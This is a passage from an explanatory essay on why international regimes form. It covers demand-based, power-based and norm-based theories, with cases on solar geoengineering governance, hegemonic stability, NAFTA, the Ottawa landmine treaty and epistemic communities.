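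A regime influences behaviour through control mechanisms, which range from voluntary codes of conduct to compulsory permits and outright bans. These mechanisms can restrain an activity or encourage it, for example by funding research. Regimes also range from those in which one body decides for everyone to polycentric ones, which have many overlapping centres of decision, from the local to the global.

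Solar radiation management (SRM), also called solar geoengineering, is the technology that most needs such choices. It would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, perhaps by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to imitate a volcanic eruption. Nobody has used it on a scale that would affect the global climate. SRM would not remove any greenhouse gas, so if a programme stopped suddenly after decades of use, the suppressed warming could return very fast, which researchers call "termination shock". They also worry about moral hazard, the risk that governments would cut emissions less because they expected SRM to limit warming.

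Both dangers create functional demand. Avoiding termination shock requires a commitment that outlasts any one government, and limiting moral hazard requires some link between SRM and emission cuts. Strategic demand arises because states would want to know what their rivals were preparing, and to have a say before a rival changed their weather. The normative case is that people who would live with the consequences should take part in the decision. Jinnah and Dove observe that most research and attempts at governance have taken place in a few rich countries, while developing countries vulnerable to climate change have the most at stake.

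These reasons lead fairly easily to control mechanisms. Rivals' suspicions and the claims of those affected justify disclosure and public participation, respectively. In UC Santa Cruz's *Climate engineering*, an account of her work, Jinnah named transparency, participation and information about funding as key functions of governance. She added a "braking" mechanism to stop research from sliding into use. Britain tried something similar in the early 2010s. A research team had to meet five criteria, on matters such as safety and public engagement, before it could receive money to test a balloon and hose that would release a small amount of water. The lead researcher eventually cancelled the test, for reasons still in dispute.

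The degree of polycentricity is harder to derive. Many universities and funding bodies can each supervise research, but they could not each choose a different average temperature for the planet. This suggests many centres for research and far fewer for deployment. Specialists disagree. Gupta, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Anticipatory governance of solar geoengineering*, reviewed the literature and described polycentric international governance as a dominant proposal among those who want strict oversight. Jinnah, a co-author of that review, called for a "centralized" architecture five years later in a paper with Dove. The reasons for governance had hardly changed in the meantime, so they seem to narrow the choice of design without settling it.

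### Splitting two technologies

Climate engineering usually also includes carbon dioxide removal, for example by planting forests or using machines to take the gas out of the air. Many specialists felt that the two should have separate rules. Jinnah, Morrow and Nicholson (2021) thought this argument was familiar but largely intuitive, and in *Splitting Climate Engineering Governance* they set out to derive it from theory. They relied on work about how the structure of a problem affects which institution suits it, a question the rational design programme had also studied.

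Countries can free-ride on each other's carbon removal, and none is likely to do enough alone, so carbon removal needs rules that get states to contribute. SRM needs rules that get states to hold back, because one country can gain from cooling that harms another. Suppose that a cooling programme costs country A 2 units and brings it 10, while country C loses 9 because its rains fail. Country A gains 8 by going ahead, although A and C together lose 1. Economists call this a "free-driver" problem, because whoever wants the most cooling can impose it on everyone else.

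Separate rules also have a drawback. McLaren and Corry, in *Clash of Geofutures and the Remaking of Planetary Order*, accept that the technologies sometimes need separate treatment but want an overarching framework for both, because either could tempt governments to delay cutting emissions. This is a good objection, because the example above leaves out emission cuts, and the two technologies are most closely connected through their effect on those cuts.

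### The Nairobi assembly of 2019

In March 2019 Switzerland brought geoengineering to the United Nations Environment Assembly in Nairobi, where governments discuss environmental policy. McLaren and Corry followed the negotiations and interviewed 29 people, including eight government delegates. They describe this as the first explicit attempt to begin shaping a global regime for geoengineering.

Switzerland and its supporters, who included Micronesia and Senegal, made a modest request to the UN's environment programme for a study. With advice from independent experts, the study would cover the state of the science, who was doing what, the likely impacts and the gaps in governance. Some commentators who favoured more research called the draft "open" and "helpful", while campaigners against geoengineering thought it too weak.

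A vocal minority led by the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it. They publicly argued that the technologies were too diverse for one study, that a study was premature, and that the work belonged with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject. The sponsors made concessions on all three points. The opponents then raised new objections, including one to a passage saying that geoengineering should not replace emission cuts. They finally said they would oppose any resolution, and the sponsors gave up.

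There were good reasons for governance in Nairobi. A study would have supplied information about a shared risk, which Keohane regarded as one of the main services of a regime, and it would have given poorer countries a better view of research conducted elsewhere. But the United States had one of the few active research programmes, and Jinnah argues that it wanted "to keep its options open". On this reading, strategic interest worked against governance, because a state that may one day want to use a technology, or is ahead in studying it, can gain from the absence of rules.

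Jinnah's framework lists reasons for wanting a regime, but it leaves out the reasons for not wanting one, how much each state cares, and how easily it can block the others. This is partly because the framework is meant to guide the design of a regime rather than to forecast whether states would agree to it. But designs based only on the reasons in favour will tend to look more attainable than they are. One of McLaren and Corry's interviewees thought geoengineering governance could come about only if negotiators did it within a week "without anyone knowing back in capitals".

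The failure has other plausible explanations. Jinnah and Nicholson (2019), in *The hidden politics of climate engineering*, found that governments disagreed even about how much governance already existed. A government that thinks existing bodies are adequate has less reason to want another study. The United States and the European Union also disagreed about precaution, meaning whether to restrict a technology before science has established that it is harmful. McLaren and Corry believe that the public objections hid deeper disagreements about whose knowledge should count and who should decide.

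Jinnah suggested at the time that separating the two technologies might break the deadlock. Switzerland came close to testing this in February 2024, when it asked the assembly for an expert group on SRM alone. Biermann and Gupta report that the first discussions already showed that consensus was far off, and this proposal failed too. Legal Planet's *the global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed* (2024) described the result as, at one level, "business as usual". Much else had changed in five years, so the comparison isn't clean, but treating the technologies together was evidently not the only obstacle.

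People also wanted SRM governed for different reasons. Gupta and colleagues distinguish four: to enable its possible use, to oversee it, to guard against unequal harms, and to restrict it. In 2023 a conference of African environment ministers called for countries not to use SRM. A supporter of research and an African minister may therefore both demand "governance" and mean opposite things by it. Counting their demands together would make a regime look more likely than it is.

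### Hall's objection

Hall (2016), in *The Social Purposes of Global Governance*, raises a more basic doubt within Acharya's own volume. He accepts that demand for global governance exists and helps explain why institutions act to provide it, but he denies that it explains where they get their power, and in particular their authority. He compares the demand-based explanation to describing a human being as a featherless biped. The description is true and may satisfy a biologist classifying the species, but a social scientist learns very little from it.

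An institution has authority when others accept that they ought to follow its decisions, which takes more than being useful to them. In 2008–9 some governments needed emergency money and the IMF had it to lend, but their need did not give the Fund authority over them, and distrust helped keep borrowers away. Hall criticizes Keohane's theory on the same grounds, reading it as deriving regimes from purely utilitarian demand.

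The best reply is that "there is a demand for global governance" is a poor statement of the theory, because it is so general that almost nothing could contradict it. A useful claim about demand specifies who wants what, from whom, and what they would give up to get it. For example, the claim that developing countries wanted emergency credit but did not want to depend on the IMF for it could turn out to be false, and it explains part of the Fund's weakness. Once demand includes normative reasons, it can also cover the wish for a fair institution, which is close to what Hall means by authority. Hall himself says that whether an answer is adequate depends on what one wants to know.

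This reply explains why a government that wants a fair institution might defer to one, but not how the government came to regard that institution as fair. In the volume, Miles Kahler treats rising powers as representing different varieties of liberalism, while Hall argues that the norms behind global governance are not always liberal and that these powers may not support a liberal order if it does not serve them. Governments could therefore all have strong normative demand for global governance but want different institutions.

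### Telling the reasons apart

If researchers cannot tell the three kinds of demand apart, they can fit the framework to any outcome after the fact. What governments say is weak evidence, because a state can easily present a selfish reason as a principle. The instruments governments ask for are also weak evidence. Gupta and colleagues found proposals for transparent research both among those who want to enable SRM and among those who want to control it strictly. Gupta and colleagues also describe their own four reasons as overlapping ideal types, and the same surely holds for functional, strategic and normative demand.

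A better approach is to look at what changes a government's mind.

| Kind of demand | What should reduce a government's support for a regime |
|---|---|
| Functional | The problem shrinks, or another arrangement solves it more cheaply |
| Strategic | A rival gains control of the regime or benefits more from it |
| Normative | The government comes to think the regime unfair or its aims wrong, even if it still benefits |

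Negotiations provide some evidence of this kind. In Nairobi, the sponsors addressed each of the original objections, but the opponents did not soften their position. Governments concerned mainly about the venue or timing should have done so, which suggests that the opponents' stated reasons were not the decisive ones. They may have been protecting their freedom of action, or they may have sincerely rejected the precautionary approach.

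The IMF case has the same limitation. Borrowers that avoided the Fund while they needed money were not acting on functional demand alone. But a developing country may resent rich countries' control of the Fund because it wants more power for itself or because it thinks the arrangement is unjust, and a larger share of the votes would satisfy it either way. Separating the two motives would require an offer that served only one of them, such as a veto for that country but not for other developing countries in the same position. A government that wanted influence would accept, while one that objected to the unfairness would have reason to refuse. States rarely receive such offers, so researchers will usually find it easier to show that a government wanted more than a solution to a shared problem than to show whether it also wanted power or fairness.

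## The power answer: strong states supply or impose the rules

Realists, who see world politics mainly as a contest for power and security, have long suspected that a few strong states decide whether a regime exists and what its rules are. They accept that regimes are useful, but doubt that most exist because most of their members wanted them. If realists are right, governments' reasons for wanting a regime matter less.

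### One state pays for order

Hegemonic stability theory began with the economist Charles Kindleberger, who argued in a 1973 book on the Great Depression that for the world economy to be stable "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". This stabilizer, or hegemon, is a state powerful enough to hold the system together, for example by buying other countries' goods when nobody else wants them. Britain played this part, and later the United States did. On Kindleberger's account, neither did so in the 1930s, because Britain was no longer able to and the United States was unwilling.

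A stable world economy is a public good for every trading country. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups usually fail to provide such goods, but that some small groups are "privileged" because one member gains enough to provide the good alone. Suppose stability is worth 100 units to all countries together and costs 45 to maintain. A country that receives half the benefit would be 5 better off even if it paid the full cost itself, while a country that receives a fifth would gain only 20 and would not pay the 45. Keohane accepted this reasoning and added that large states have more incentive to organise others.

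Hegemonic stability theory allows that states may willingly cooperate under common rules, for example by cutting tariffs. But making and enforcing the rules also takes resources, and Hasenclever and colleagues explain that the theory denies that states will share that burden. Every government could therefore want a regime and still have to wait for a hegemon to supply it. This is the theory's best argument against explanations based on demand alone.

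The political scientist Robert Gilpin gave a harsher account than Kindleberger's, in which the dominant state arranges the world economy to suit itself and uses its power to make other states comply. Snidal, in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985), distinguished "benevolent" and "coercive" strands of the theory. Small states free-ride on the leader in the benevolent strand, while in the coercive one the leader can make them contribute, much as a government collects taxes.

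Krasner tested the link between power and open trade in 1976. *Theories of international regimes* (Haggard and Simmons, 1987) summarises his results: the theory fitted 1820–79, 1880–1900 and 1945–60, but not 1900–13, 1919–39 or the years after 1960. Three periods out of six is weak support, especially as scholars had drawn the theory from the British and American cases. Haggard and Simmons also cite Timothy McKeown's argument that Britain did not actively encourage free trade in the 19th century. Other researchers have found regimes that formed without a hegemon, in the Arctic and between East and West during the Cold War.

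More recent events give the theory some support. In *After the Trade War*, Froman (2025), the United States Trade Representative from 2013 to 2017, declares the global trading system dead. He writes that the WTO can no longer negotiate, monitor or enforce its members' commitments, and that American tariffs of ten to more than 50 per cent on dozens of countries have pushed aside the principle of equal treatment. In his view, both the United States and China now clearly prefer a system based on power. Any demand that other members still had for the old rules was not enough to uphold them. But the United States turned against the rules while it was still powerful enough to threaten dozens of countries at once, so a lack of strength doesn't explain the change. A hegemon must also be willing to uphold the rules, and a theory about the distribution of power does little to explain that willingness.

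### A few large states can do the same

Snidal objected that both strands of the theory assume that the issue is a public good and that states cannot act collectively. The first assumption often fails. Free trade, for instance, is a doubtful public good, because a country can shut out another country's exports. Gowa writes in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* that by 1989 critics had attacked the theory's premises about free trade, public goods and privileged groups.

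The second assumption leaves out part of Olson's theory, which allowed for groups in which no member would pay alone but each would notice if another stopped paying. Suppose the hegemon in the example declines and two other states rise, until each of the three receives 22 of the 100 units and small countries share the remaining 34. Nobody will now pay the 45 alone. But if the three split the cost, each pays 15 and is 7 better off. If one of them drops out, the other two would together receive 44 for a cost of 45, so they would stop as well. The state that dropped out would save 15 but lose 22. Each of the three therefore has good reason to keep paying.

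Whether the good is provided depends on the smallest number of countries that would gain by providing it without anyone else's help, not on the total number of countries. Theorists call this smallest number *k*. In the example, *k* is three whether there are ten small countries or a hundred. Inequality between states makes provision easier, because large states receive more of the benefit and fewer of them are needed.

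The former hegemon now gains 7, up from 5 when it paid for everything. Snidal's formal models likewise showed that a hegemon's decline can leave states collectively better off and spread the benefits more fairly. In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) agreed that cooperation need not vanish as hegemony declines, but they considered Snidal's argument for this ill-founded and offered a different model.

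The result depends on the exact cost. If the cost falls from 45 to 40, any two of the three would gain by carrying on without the third, so each is tempted to leave the job to the others. A lower cost can therefore make cooperation harder to organise. This may be why *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* holds that great powers can act as a "group hegemon" only if an institutional arrangement shapes their behaviour. Snidal applied his reasoning to the United States, Japan and Germany, which already had regimes to bargain in. A small group of large states can thus replace the hegemon, but it needs the information and meeting places that Keohane thought regimes provide.

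### When a rival gains more

Each state in these examples cares only about its own gains. Kenneth Waltz, whose 1979 book *Theory of International Politics* is a standard statement of modern realism, thought this unrealistic for states that might one day fight each other. He wrote that insecure states ask "Who will gain more?", because the state that gains more may use its extra gain to damage or destroy the other.

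Joseph Grieco used this to criticize Keohane, who saw cheating by partners as the main danger of anarchy. Grieco argued that anarchy also leaves each state responsible for its own survival, so a state may refuse a deal because of how the gains are divided, even if neither side would cheat.

Suppose an agreement to share technology would bring state A 4 units and state B 8. Let *w* be how much A minds each unit by which B gains more. A then values the deal at 4 − *w* × (8 − 4), or 4 − 4*w*, and signs if *w* is less than 1. If *w* is 2, the deal is worth −4 to A, so A refuses, even though it would gain 4 units and B would keep every promise. Better monitoring would not help, because A objects to B's larger gain rather than to the risk of cheating. If B transferred 2 units to A, each would gain 6 and A would sign.

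Grieco thought *w* varies with circumstances. In his view, states mind falling behind but are not determined to get ahead whatever the consequences. He expected *w* to be lower between close allies, between states with a common enemy, and where one state is so much stronger that no agreement could change their ranking. He also expected it to be lower in economic matters than in security, and wherever the gains are hard to turn into military strength or bargaining power.

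The number of states matters too. If A and B are the only states, the deal leaves A 4 units behind. If there is a third state that gains nothing, the average gain of A's two rivals is 4, the same as A's own. In a world of ten states, the other nine gain less than 1 each on average, and if A refused deals that they accept, it would fall behind most of them. In 1991 Snidal similarly concluded that relative gains are unlikely to matter much when more than two states are involved, or when the gains from cooperation are large. But comparing A with the average rival makes sense only if A fears all the others equally. If B is the only rival that could threaten A, as American and Chinese officials may see each other in AI, the other eight states do little to ease A's worry about B's larger gain.

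Grieco tested his theory on a case that should have suited Keohane's. In the Tokyo Round of GATT talks, from 1973 to 1979, close trading partners, most of them military allies, negotiated six codes on non-tariff trade barriers. Grieco found that concern about cheating could not explain why some codes later worked better than others. The codes on government purchasing and technical barriers both ran into trouble. They benefited the European Community, but they benefited the United States and Japan more, and the Europeans feared losing ground in advanced technology. This is good evidence that relative gains can matter even among friendly states, but it comes from only two codes. Hasenclever and colleagues judge that the results for the other four were more or less consistent with either theory.

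John Mearsheimer went further than Grieco, arguing in a 1994–95 article that relative gains must be states' main concern when they consider cooperating, and that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior". He argued that NATO helped keep the peace during the Cold War only because it reflected the balance of power between the two sides.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied that Mearsheimer did not specify the conditions under which his claims hold. He himself conceded that relative gains matter less when the threat of aggressive war is low, for instance when each side could retaliate after a nuclear attack. They also asked why major governments commit money and reputation to institutions if institutions make no difference. Mearsheimer had attributed this to American policymakers' hostility to realism, but Keohane and Martin found that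 explanation hard to reconcile with the prominence of realist ideas in policy debates.

Keohane and Martin argued that concern about relative gains can even increase the need for institutions. A regime can give its members information about how the gains are being shared, for example by disclosing what allies spend on their armed forces, and can help balance those gains over time. Despite the tone of the debate between the two camps, Grieco had already made much the same point when he suggested that regimes could arrange side-payments and hold regular reviews at which dissatisfied members ask for changes.

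Mearsheimer and his critics, Keohane and Martin, still disagreed about the evidence. In 1990 Mearsheimer had predicted that without the Soviet threat the United States would probably leave Europe, NATO might break up, and the European Community would probably weaken. By 1995 both organizations were taking in new members. Their growth counts against his forecast, but it doesn't show how much influence NATO had apart from the United States, its strongest member. Keohane and Martin admitted that institutions rarely change while everything else stays the same.

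They had a better example in the Falklands War of 1982, which Martin had studied. Britain wanted other countries to impose sanctions on Argentina. Its partners in the European Community did so, partly because the sanctions were linked to contributions to the Community's budget, and that link would not have existed without the institution. Outside the Community, the only other significant support came from Commonwealth countries and the United States, and the Americans waited until fighting had begun.

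### Life on the Pareto frontier

In a 1991 article subtitled "Life on the Pareto Frontier", Krasner argued that the main dispute between states is usually over where on that frontier they end up. An arrangement is on the frontier if no state can gain from a change unless another loses. Keohane had asked how states reach the frontier. Krasner thought that arguments about cheating missed the main difficulty.

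In the earlier coordination game about equipment standards, A prefers standard 1 by 4 to 3, B prefers standard 2 by the same margin, and failure to agree leaves each with 1. Both common standards are on the frontier, and perfect information would not settle which one to choose. Krasner described three ways in which power might:

- A strong state can decide who takes part. If A agrees standard 1 with other countries first, B has no say in the choice.
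- It can decide who moves first. Once A has irrevocably built to standard 1, B can choose only between 3 and 1.
- It can alter what the choices are worth. If A can impose a penalty of 4 on B for using standard 2, B will use standard 1 whatever A does.

A state that needs the agreement less can also threaten to walk away, as the United States did in the postal union.

Krasner's main case was international communications. Every state wanted rules for sharing out radio frequencies, because interference would have hurt them all, but they fought over who should get what. Geoffrey Garrett found something similar in the European Community's internal market. Several designs would have raised total welfare by about the same amount, but governments preferred different ones because each design favoured different members. The members' shared need for a common market therefore does not explain why they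 got the one they did.

Power did not settle everything in communications, because rules that strong states once accepted can later help weak ones. The International Telecommunication Union gave each member one vote, so technologically advanced countries could not simply ignore developing ones when allocating frequencies and satellite positions.

### Joining because others will go ahead

In Krasner's examples everybody at least prefers some agreement to none. Gruber (1999), in *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation*, argued that a state may join a regime voluntarily while expecting to be worse off than it was before the regime existed. He called the source of this "go-it-alone power". Imagine three states, each worth 10 to begin with:

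| State | No regime | Regime of A and B only | All three join |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 6 |

A and B will go ahead whatever C does, because 12 is better than 10. C would like to keep its 10, but it can now get only 4 outside or 6 inside, so it joins and ends up 4 units worse off than before. A and B gain 6 between them and could compensate C in full, but they don't need to, since C will join anyway.

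This differs from ordinary coercion because nobody has to threaten C. Keohane had recognised that strong states can worsen other countries' alternatives. His claim that states join when membership leaves them better off still holds if one compares 6 with 4, but that does not mean C has benefited from the regime.

Go-it-alone power works only when a regime harms the states outside it. If states A and B form a trading bloc, state C's exporters may lose customers to competitors inside the bloc. If A and B agreed to clean up the air instead, C would benefit without joining and be tempted to free-ride. Gruber's argument is therefore strongest for markets and money, and weakest for public goods.

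Gruber's *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power* (1999) deals with the European Monetary System, a 1979 arrangement to limit swings in exchange rates. He argues that Italy and Britain would have preferred to keep floating rates and joined only because France and Germany could have gone ahead without them. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999), he makes a similar claim about the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994. The governments of Mexico and Canada "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" the agreement, he writes, although nobody bullied them.

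Canada fits this description fairly well. Cameron, in *North American Free Trade, Public Goods, and Asymmetrical Bargaining*, reports that Canadian politicians were reluctant and expected neither substantial economic benefits nor more political influence from a three-way deal. Mexico is harder for Gruber to explain. Cameron says Mexico sought economic benefits, and Lusztig and James credit Mexican President Carlos Salinas with initiating the agreement. According to *No Turning Back* (2016), Mexico wanted to lock in ambitious market reforms, which looks like real demand for a regime.

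But the same book says that Mexico made its request in response to the earlier deal between Canada and the United States, as a government afraid of being left out would have done. Mexico's public statements do not help much. Lusztig and James note that in the spring of 1990 Salinas was exploring free trade but, fearing a backlash at home, denied that he wanted a trade deal with the United States. Gruber may be right about Mexico, but its joining does not show that he is. To settle the matter, we would need to know whether Salinas would have wanted an agreement if Canada had never signed one.

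Whatever the truth about NAFTA, the numerical example shows that a state may join a regime only because it would rather be in than out once others have gone ahead, so joining does not prove demand for the regime. Two or three enthusiastic states may have created a regime that nearly every state later joined. To find out whether the other members wanted it, researchers need to know whether those states would have vetoed its creation if they could. Gruber (2004), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, therefore advised scholars to focus on the states that mind the status quo least or can end it, because their preferences will matter most. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praised Gruber's insight into why states join institutions but disagreed with his explanation of why institutions have become stronger and more numerous.

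### Predictions that differ from the functional theory's

If regimes exist mainly to solve problems, their strength should depend on how serious the problems are and how much trouble a regime saves. Power theorists expect regimes to change when power shifts between states, even if the problem stays the same. A regime's slow decline after a hegemon weakens does little to decide between these views, because Keohane also expected regimes to outlast their founders. The content of the rules is a better test. In satellite communications, Kai-Uwe Schrogl found that principles of equality helped poorer countries unite, but that reform came only after their material position had improved. Hegemonic stability theory would not predict that the principles would help, and a purely functional theory does not explain why reform was delayed.

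The theories also differ on when deals fail. Keohane expected regimes to rescue deals that would benefit everyone. Grieco's theory implies that some of these deals will fail even when every party knows exactly what it would gain and trusts the others to comply. Better information could even make a deal less likely, by showing one party how much more another would get.

Gruber's theory has the most distinctive implication, that some members would be glad to see their regime disappear. They would not leave by themselves, since that would take them from 6 to 4. But if A and B could no longer go ahead without them, these members would try to restore the old arrangement, whereas members that had gained from the regime would try to save it.

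## Where demand comes from: norms, experts and domestic politics

Gruber's example assigns each state a payoff for every outcome, and Keohane's theory starts with governments that already want certain agreements. Neither explains how governments form these preferences. This is a serious gap, because a government can change its mind about a regime while the problem and the balance of power stay much the same. Campaigners may convince it that a practice is wrong, scientists may alert it to a danger, or an election may give different voters and firms influence over it.

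### How a norm spreads

A norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for a certain kind of actor, such as a state. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a norm "life cycle" that begins with "norm entrepreneurs". One was Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to campaign for the neutrality of wounded soldiers and medical staff. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and bring about the first Geneva Convention. Commanders regarded captured medical staff as spoils of war, so Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims.

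Entrepreneurs like Dunant often have nothing to gain, and Finnemore and Sikkink find their motives hard to explain without empathy, altruism and belief in a cause. Once enough states have adopted a norm, it reaches a tipping point and "cascades": other governments adopt it quickly, even without domestic pressure. These governments want to fit in, be well thought of and look legitimate, partly because citizens judge their own government by comparing it with others. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop debating the norm, as they have largely stopped debating whether women should vote.

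Women's suffrage also provides the best data on how norms spread. Twenty countries adopted it between 1848, when American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, and 1930. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years, so the rate rose from one country every four years to more than two a year. Until 1930, countries adopted it only under strong pressure from their own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries did so without any such pressure. The first to adopt it were New Zealand, Australia and Finland, none of them a dominant power. The United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later.

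The order in which countries adopted women's suffrage is hard to explain with a theory of power. Its spread is hard to explain at all with a functional theory, since a country's neighbours gain nothing obvious when its women vote. However, not every late adopter was imitating others. Some were new states writing their first constitutions, and Japan gave women the vote under American occupation.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of all states have adopted them, and that some states matter more than others. A ban on a weapon, for example, needs support from countries that make the weapon. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that scholars have not explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will.

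The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model shows why the spread of norms is hard to predict. In a hypothetical group of ten states, each will adopt a norm once a certain number of others have. One state needs no others, another needs one, another needs two, and so on up to nine. The first state adopts the norm, which brings in the second, and eventually all ten adopt it. If the state that needed three others needs four instead, adoption stops at three states, although the other nine have the same attitudes as before. Someone who saw only the results would conclude that demand for the norm was universal in one case and weak in the other.

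### The ban on landmines

In 1992 six non-governmental organisations began a campaign to ban landmines, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged governments at a conference in Ottawa to adopt a treaty banning anti-personnel mines within a year. They agreed on a text in Oslo in September 1997, and the treaty came into force in March 1999.

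| Date | What states did | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| October 1996 | Took part in the Ottawa conference | 50 |
| May 1997 | Supported a ban | 60 |
| June 1997 | Signed a declaration in Brussels | 97 |
| December 1997 | Signed the treaty | 122 |
| 2025, before withdrawals | Belonged to the treaty | 166 |

Finnemore and Sikkink place the tipping point in May 1997, when the 60 supporters made up about a third of all states. Support did grow quickly after that, and France and Britain, which both produced mines, began to support a ban in the middle of the year. But the starting date of the cascade is uncertain, because the rows of the table are counts of different things and the Brussels meeting gave governments an occasion to declare their support. Governments had also shown wide support before May 1997. In December 1996, 155 states voted at the United Nations to pursue a ban and none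 voted against, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Adoption of the Convention*.

The negotiators also disagreed about verification, which Keohane considered essential. In April 1997 Germany hosted 121 states for a meeting on the subject. Some argued that the ban could not work without detailed verification. Others thought the treaty was essentially humanitarian and needed a clear norm above all. The final text requires members to report on their mines but sets up no standing inspectorate, so the treaty relies heavily on governments' reluctance to be seen breaking it.

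The United States, China and Russia did not sign the Ottawa landmine treaty (*122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, Arms Control Today). Hegemonic stability theory would predict a weak regime or none. Petrova, who compared the mine ban with the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, argues that such norms can spread *because* great powers oppose them, when campaigners and leading states push for change. The norm also seems to have affected the United States, which never joined. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that the country stopped producing new mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and led the world in funding humanitarian mine clearance.

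Support for the ban has since weakened. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2025 the American defence secretary also ended restrictions on where American forces could use mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020.

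The five joined late, between 2003 and 2012 (Delval and Rogers 2026, *Legality and Reality*). If they joined mainly to fit in, as the life cycle suggests late adopters do, it makes sense that they left when membership began to look dangerous. A simpler explanation is that they are near Russia. Norway also borders Russia, but it belonged to the core group that promoted the ban, and it has stayed. Norway is only one country, though, and its border with Russia is short and remote.

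### Norms from outside the West

Finnemore and Sikkink observe that Western norms are more likely to spread, and that nearly all the early leaders on women's suffrage were Western. Acharya has objected that such accounts treat the rest of the world as merely learning from the West. In a 2004 article on Southeast Asia, he described "localisation", in which local leaders rework a foreign idea to fit what people in the region already believe.

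As evidence, he compared two ideas that reached the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) from outside in the 1990s. Its members adapted "cooperative security", an idea with European roots, and set up a regional forum based on it in 1994. In 1998 they turned down a Thai proposal to discuss one another's internal affairs when these affected the region. They could fit the forum into their long-standing norm of non-interference, but the Thai proposal contradicted that norm.

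States outside the West also create norms. Latin American countries and the United States adopted a declaration of human rights in the spring of 1948, about seven months before the United Nations did. Mexico, the Philippines and South Africa belonged to the core group behind the mine ban, and a South African diplomat, J. S. Selebi, chaired the final negotiations in Oslo. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, Nelson Mandela's support for the ban was especially influential with other African governments. A researcher who looks for demand only in the West will miss some of it, and may conclude that a state rejects a norm when it objects only to one version of it.

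### Experts who identify the problem

Some problems are too technical for governments to notice unaided. No minister could have wanted to protect the ozone layer until scientists explained that it was in danger. Haas (1992) argues that this kind of uncertainty creates a demand for advice. Whereas Keohane focuses on governments' need to know what their partners intend, Haas focuses on their need to understand how the world works, and so what they should want from those partners.

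He calls one possible source of this advice an "epistemic community". It is a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging evidence
- a practical programme for dealing with it.

When officials ask such a network for advice, its members can define the problem and propose policies. If members also gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence may outlast the request.

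Haas's main case was the Mediterranean, where in 1975 the surrounding countries, some of them enemies, adopted an action plan against pollution. Haas argued in *Do regimes matter?* (1989) that the plan empowered a group of experts who then redirected their governments towards new objectives. In Finnemore and Sikkink's summary, ecologists persuaded governments to create new clean-up agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. According to Haas, Algeria's government at first saw pollution control as a threat to industrialisation, but came to support it as Algerian scientists became involved.

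Keohane expected governments to want agreements first and build a regime afterwards. In the Mediterranean, though, much of the demand for stricter controls came from people whom the regime had made more powerful. A weak regime may therefore be worth having if it gives experts some influence, even when its members want little from it at first. But Haas's evidence is about policy, and governments can adopt similar policies without making the sea much cleaner.

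It is also hard to tell whether ecologists cause stronger pollution policies, because governments that already care about pollution are likely to hire more ecologists. Algeria's case is more persuasive evidence than a comparison of countries at one moment, because its government changed its position over time.

Haas accepted that the international distribution of power strongly affects whether states follow experts' preferences. His collection covered seven groups of experts, working on subjects as different as whaling, food aid, bank regulation and nuclear arms control. In one of the studies, John Ikenberry examined the economists who helped Britain and the United States plan the postwar economy, and found that experts could reach agreement only on matters removed from political controversy.

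### When experts disagree

In the case of geoengineering, a small network helped create demand for international governance without agreeing on what should be done. Möller (2023), in *The Emergence of Geoengineering*, asks why people come to think that something needs governing at all. Researchers long treated deliberate changes to the climate as a marginal and highly controversial idea. She explains how the idea spread from this network and became what she calls a "governance object", which people considered worthy of research funding and in need of international governance.

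In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on ozone, published a landmark article about injecting sulphur into the upper atmosphere. By 2010 a committee of the British parliament had published a report on how to regulate geoengineering. The demand for rules came well before the activity they would cover. By 2019, when Switzerland asked in Nairobi for a study, researchers had already decided what counted as geoengineering and which of its dangers deserved attention.

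But these researchers wanted governance for conflicting purposes. In Haas's terms, they were not an epistemic community, because they shared some beliefs about causes but lacked common values and a common programme. They could put geoengineering on the agenda but could not offer governments an agreed solution.

Haas's theory is much less informative when experts disagree. Expert agreement limits what a government can plausibly say, but without it a government can choose the experts who support what it already wanted, and we still have to explain why it wanted that. Politicians may also act without expert agreement. In 1982, after years of campaigning by environmentalists, the International Whaling Commission voted for a pause in commercial whaling that its own scientific committee had not recommended.

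Defining epistemic communities as groups that agree also lets researchers explain away every failure by saying the experts were not really united. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure how far the experts agreed before governments decided, using their publications and testimony from the time.

### Governments and the groups behind them

Haggard and Simmons concluded in 1987 that the main failing of research on regimes was its neglect of domestic politics. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik tried to correct this in a 1997 article that set out what he called a liberal theory of international politics. He starts with individuals and groups who want different things. Every government represents some of them better than others, and the wishes of those it represents best determine what it seeks abroad. Whether states cooperate depends mainly on how compatible their governments'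 aims are.

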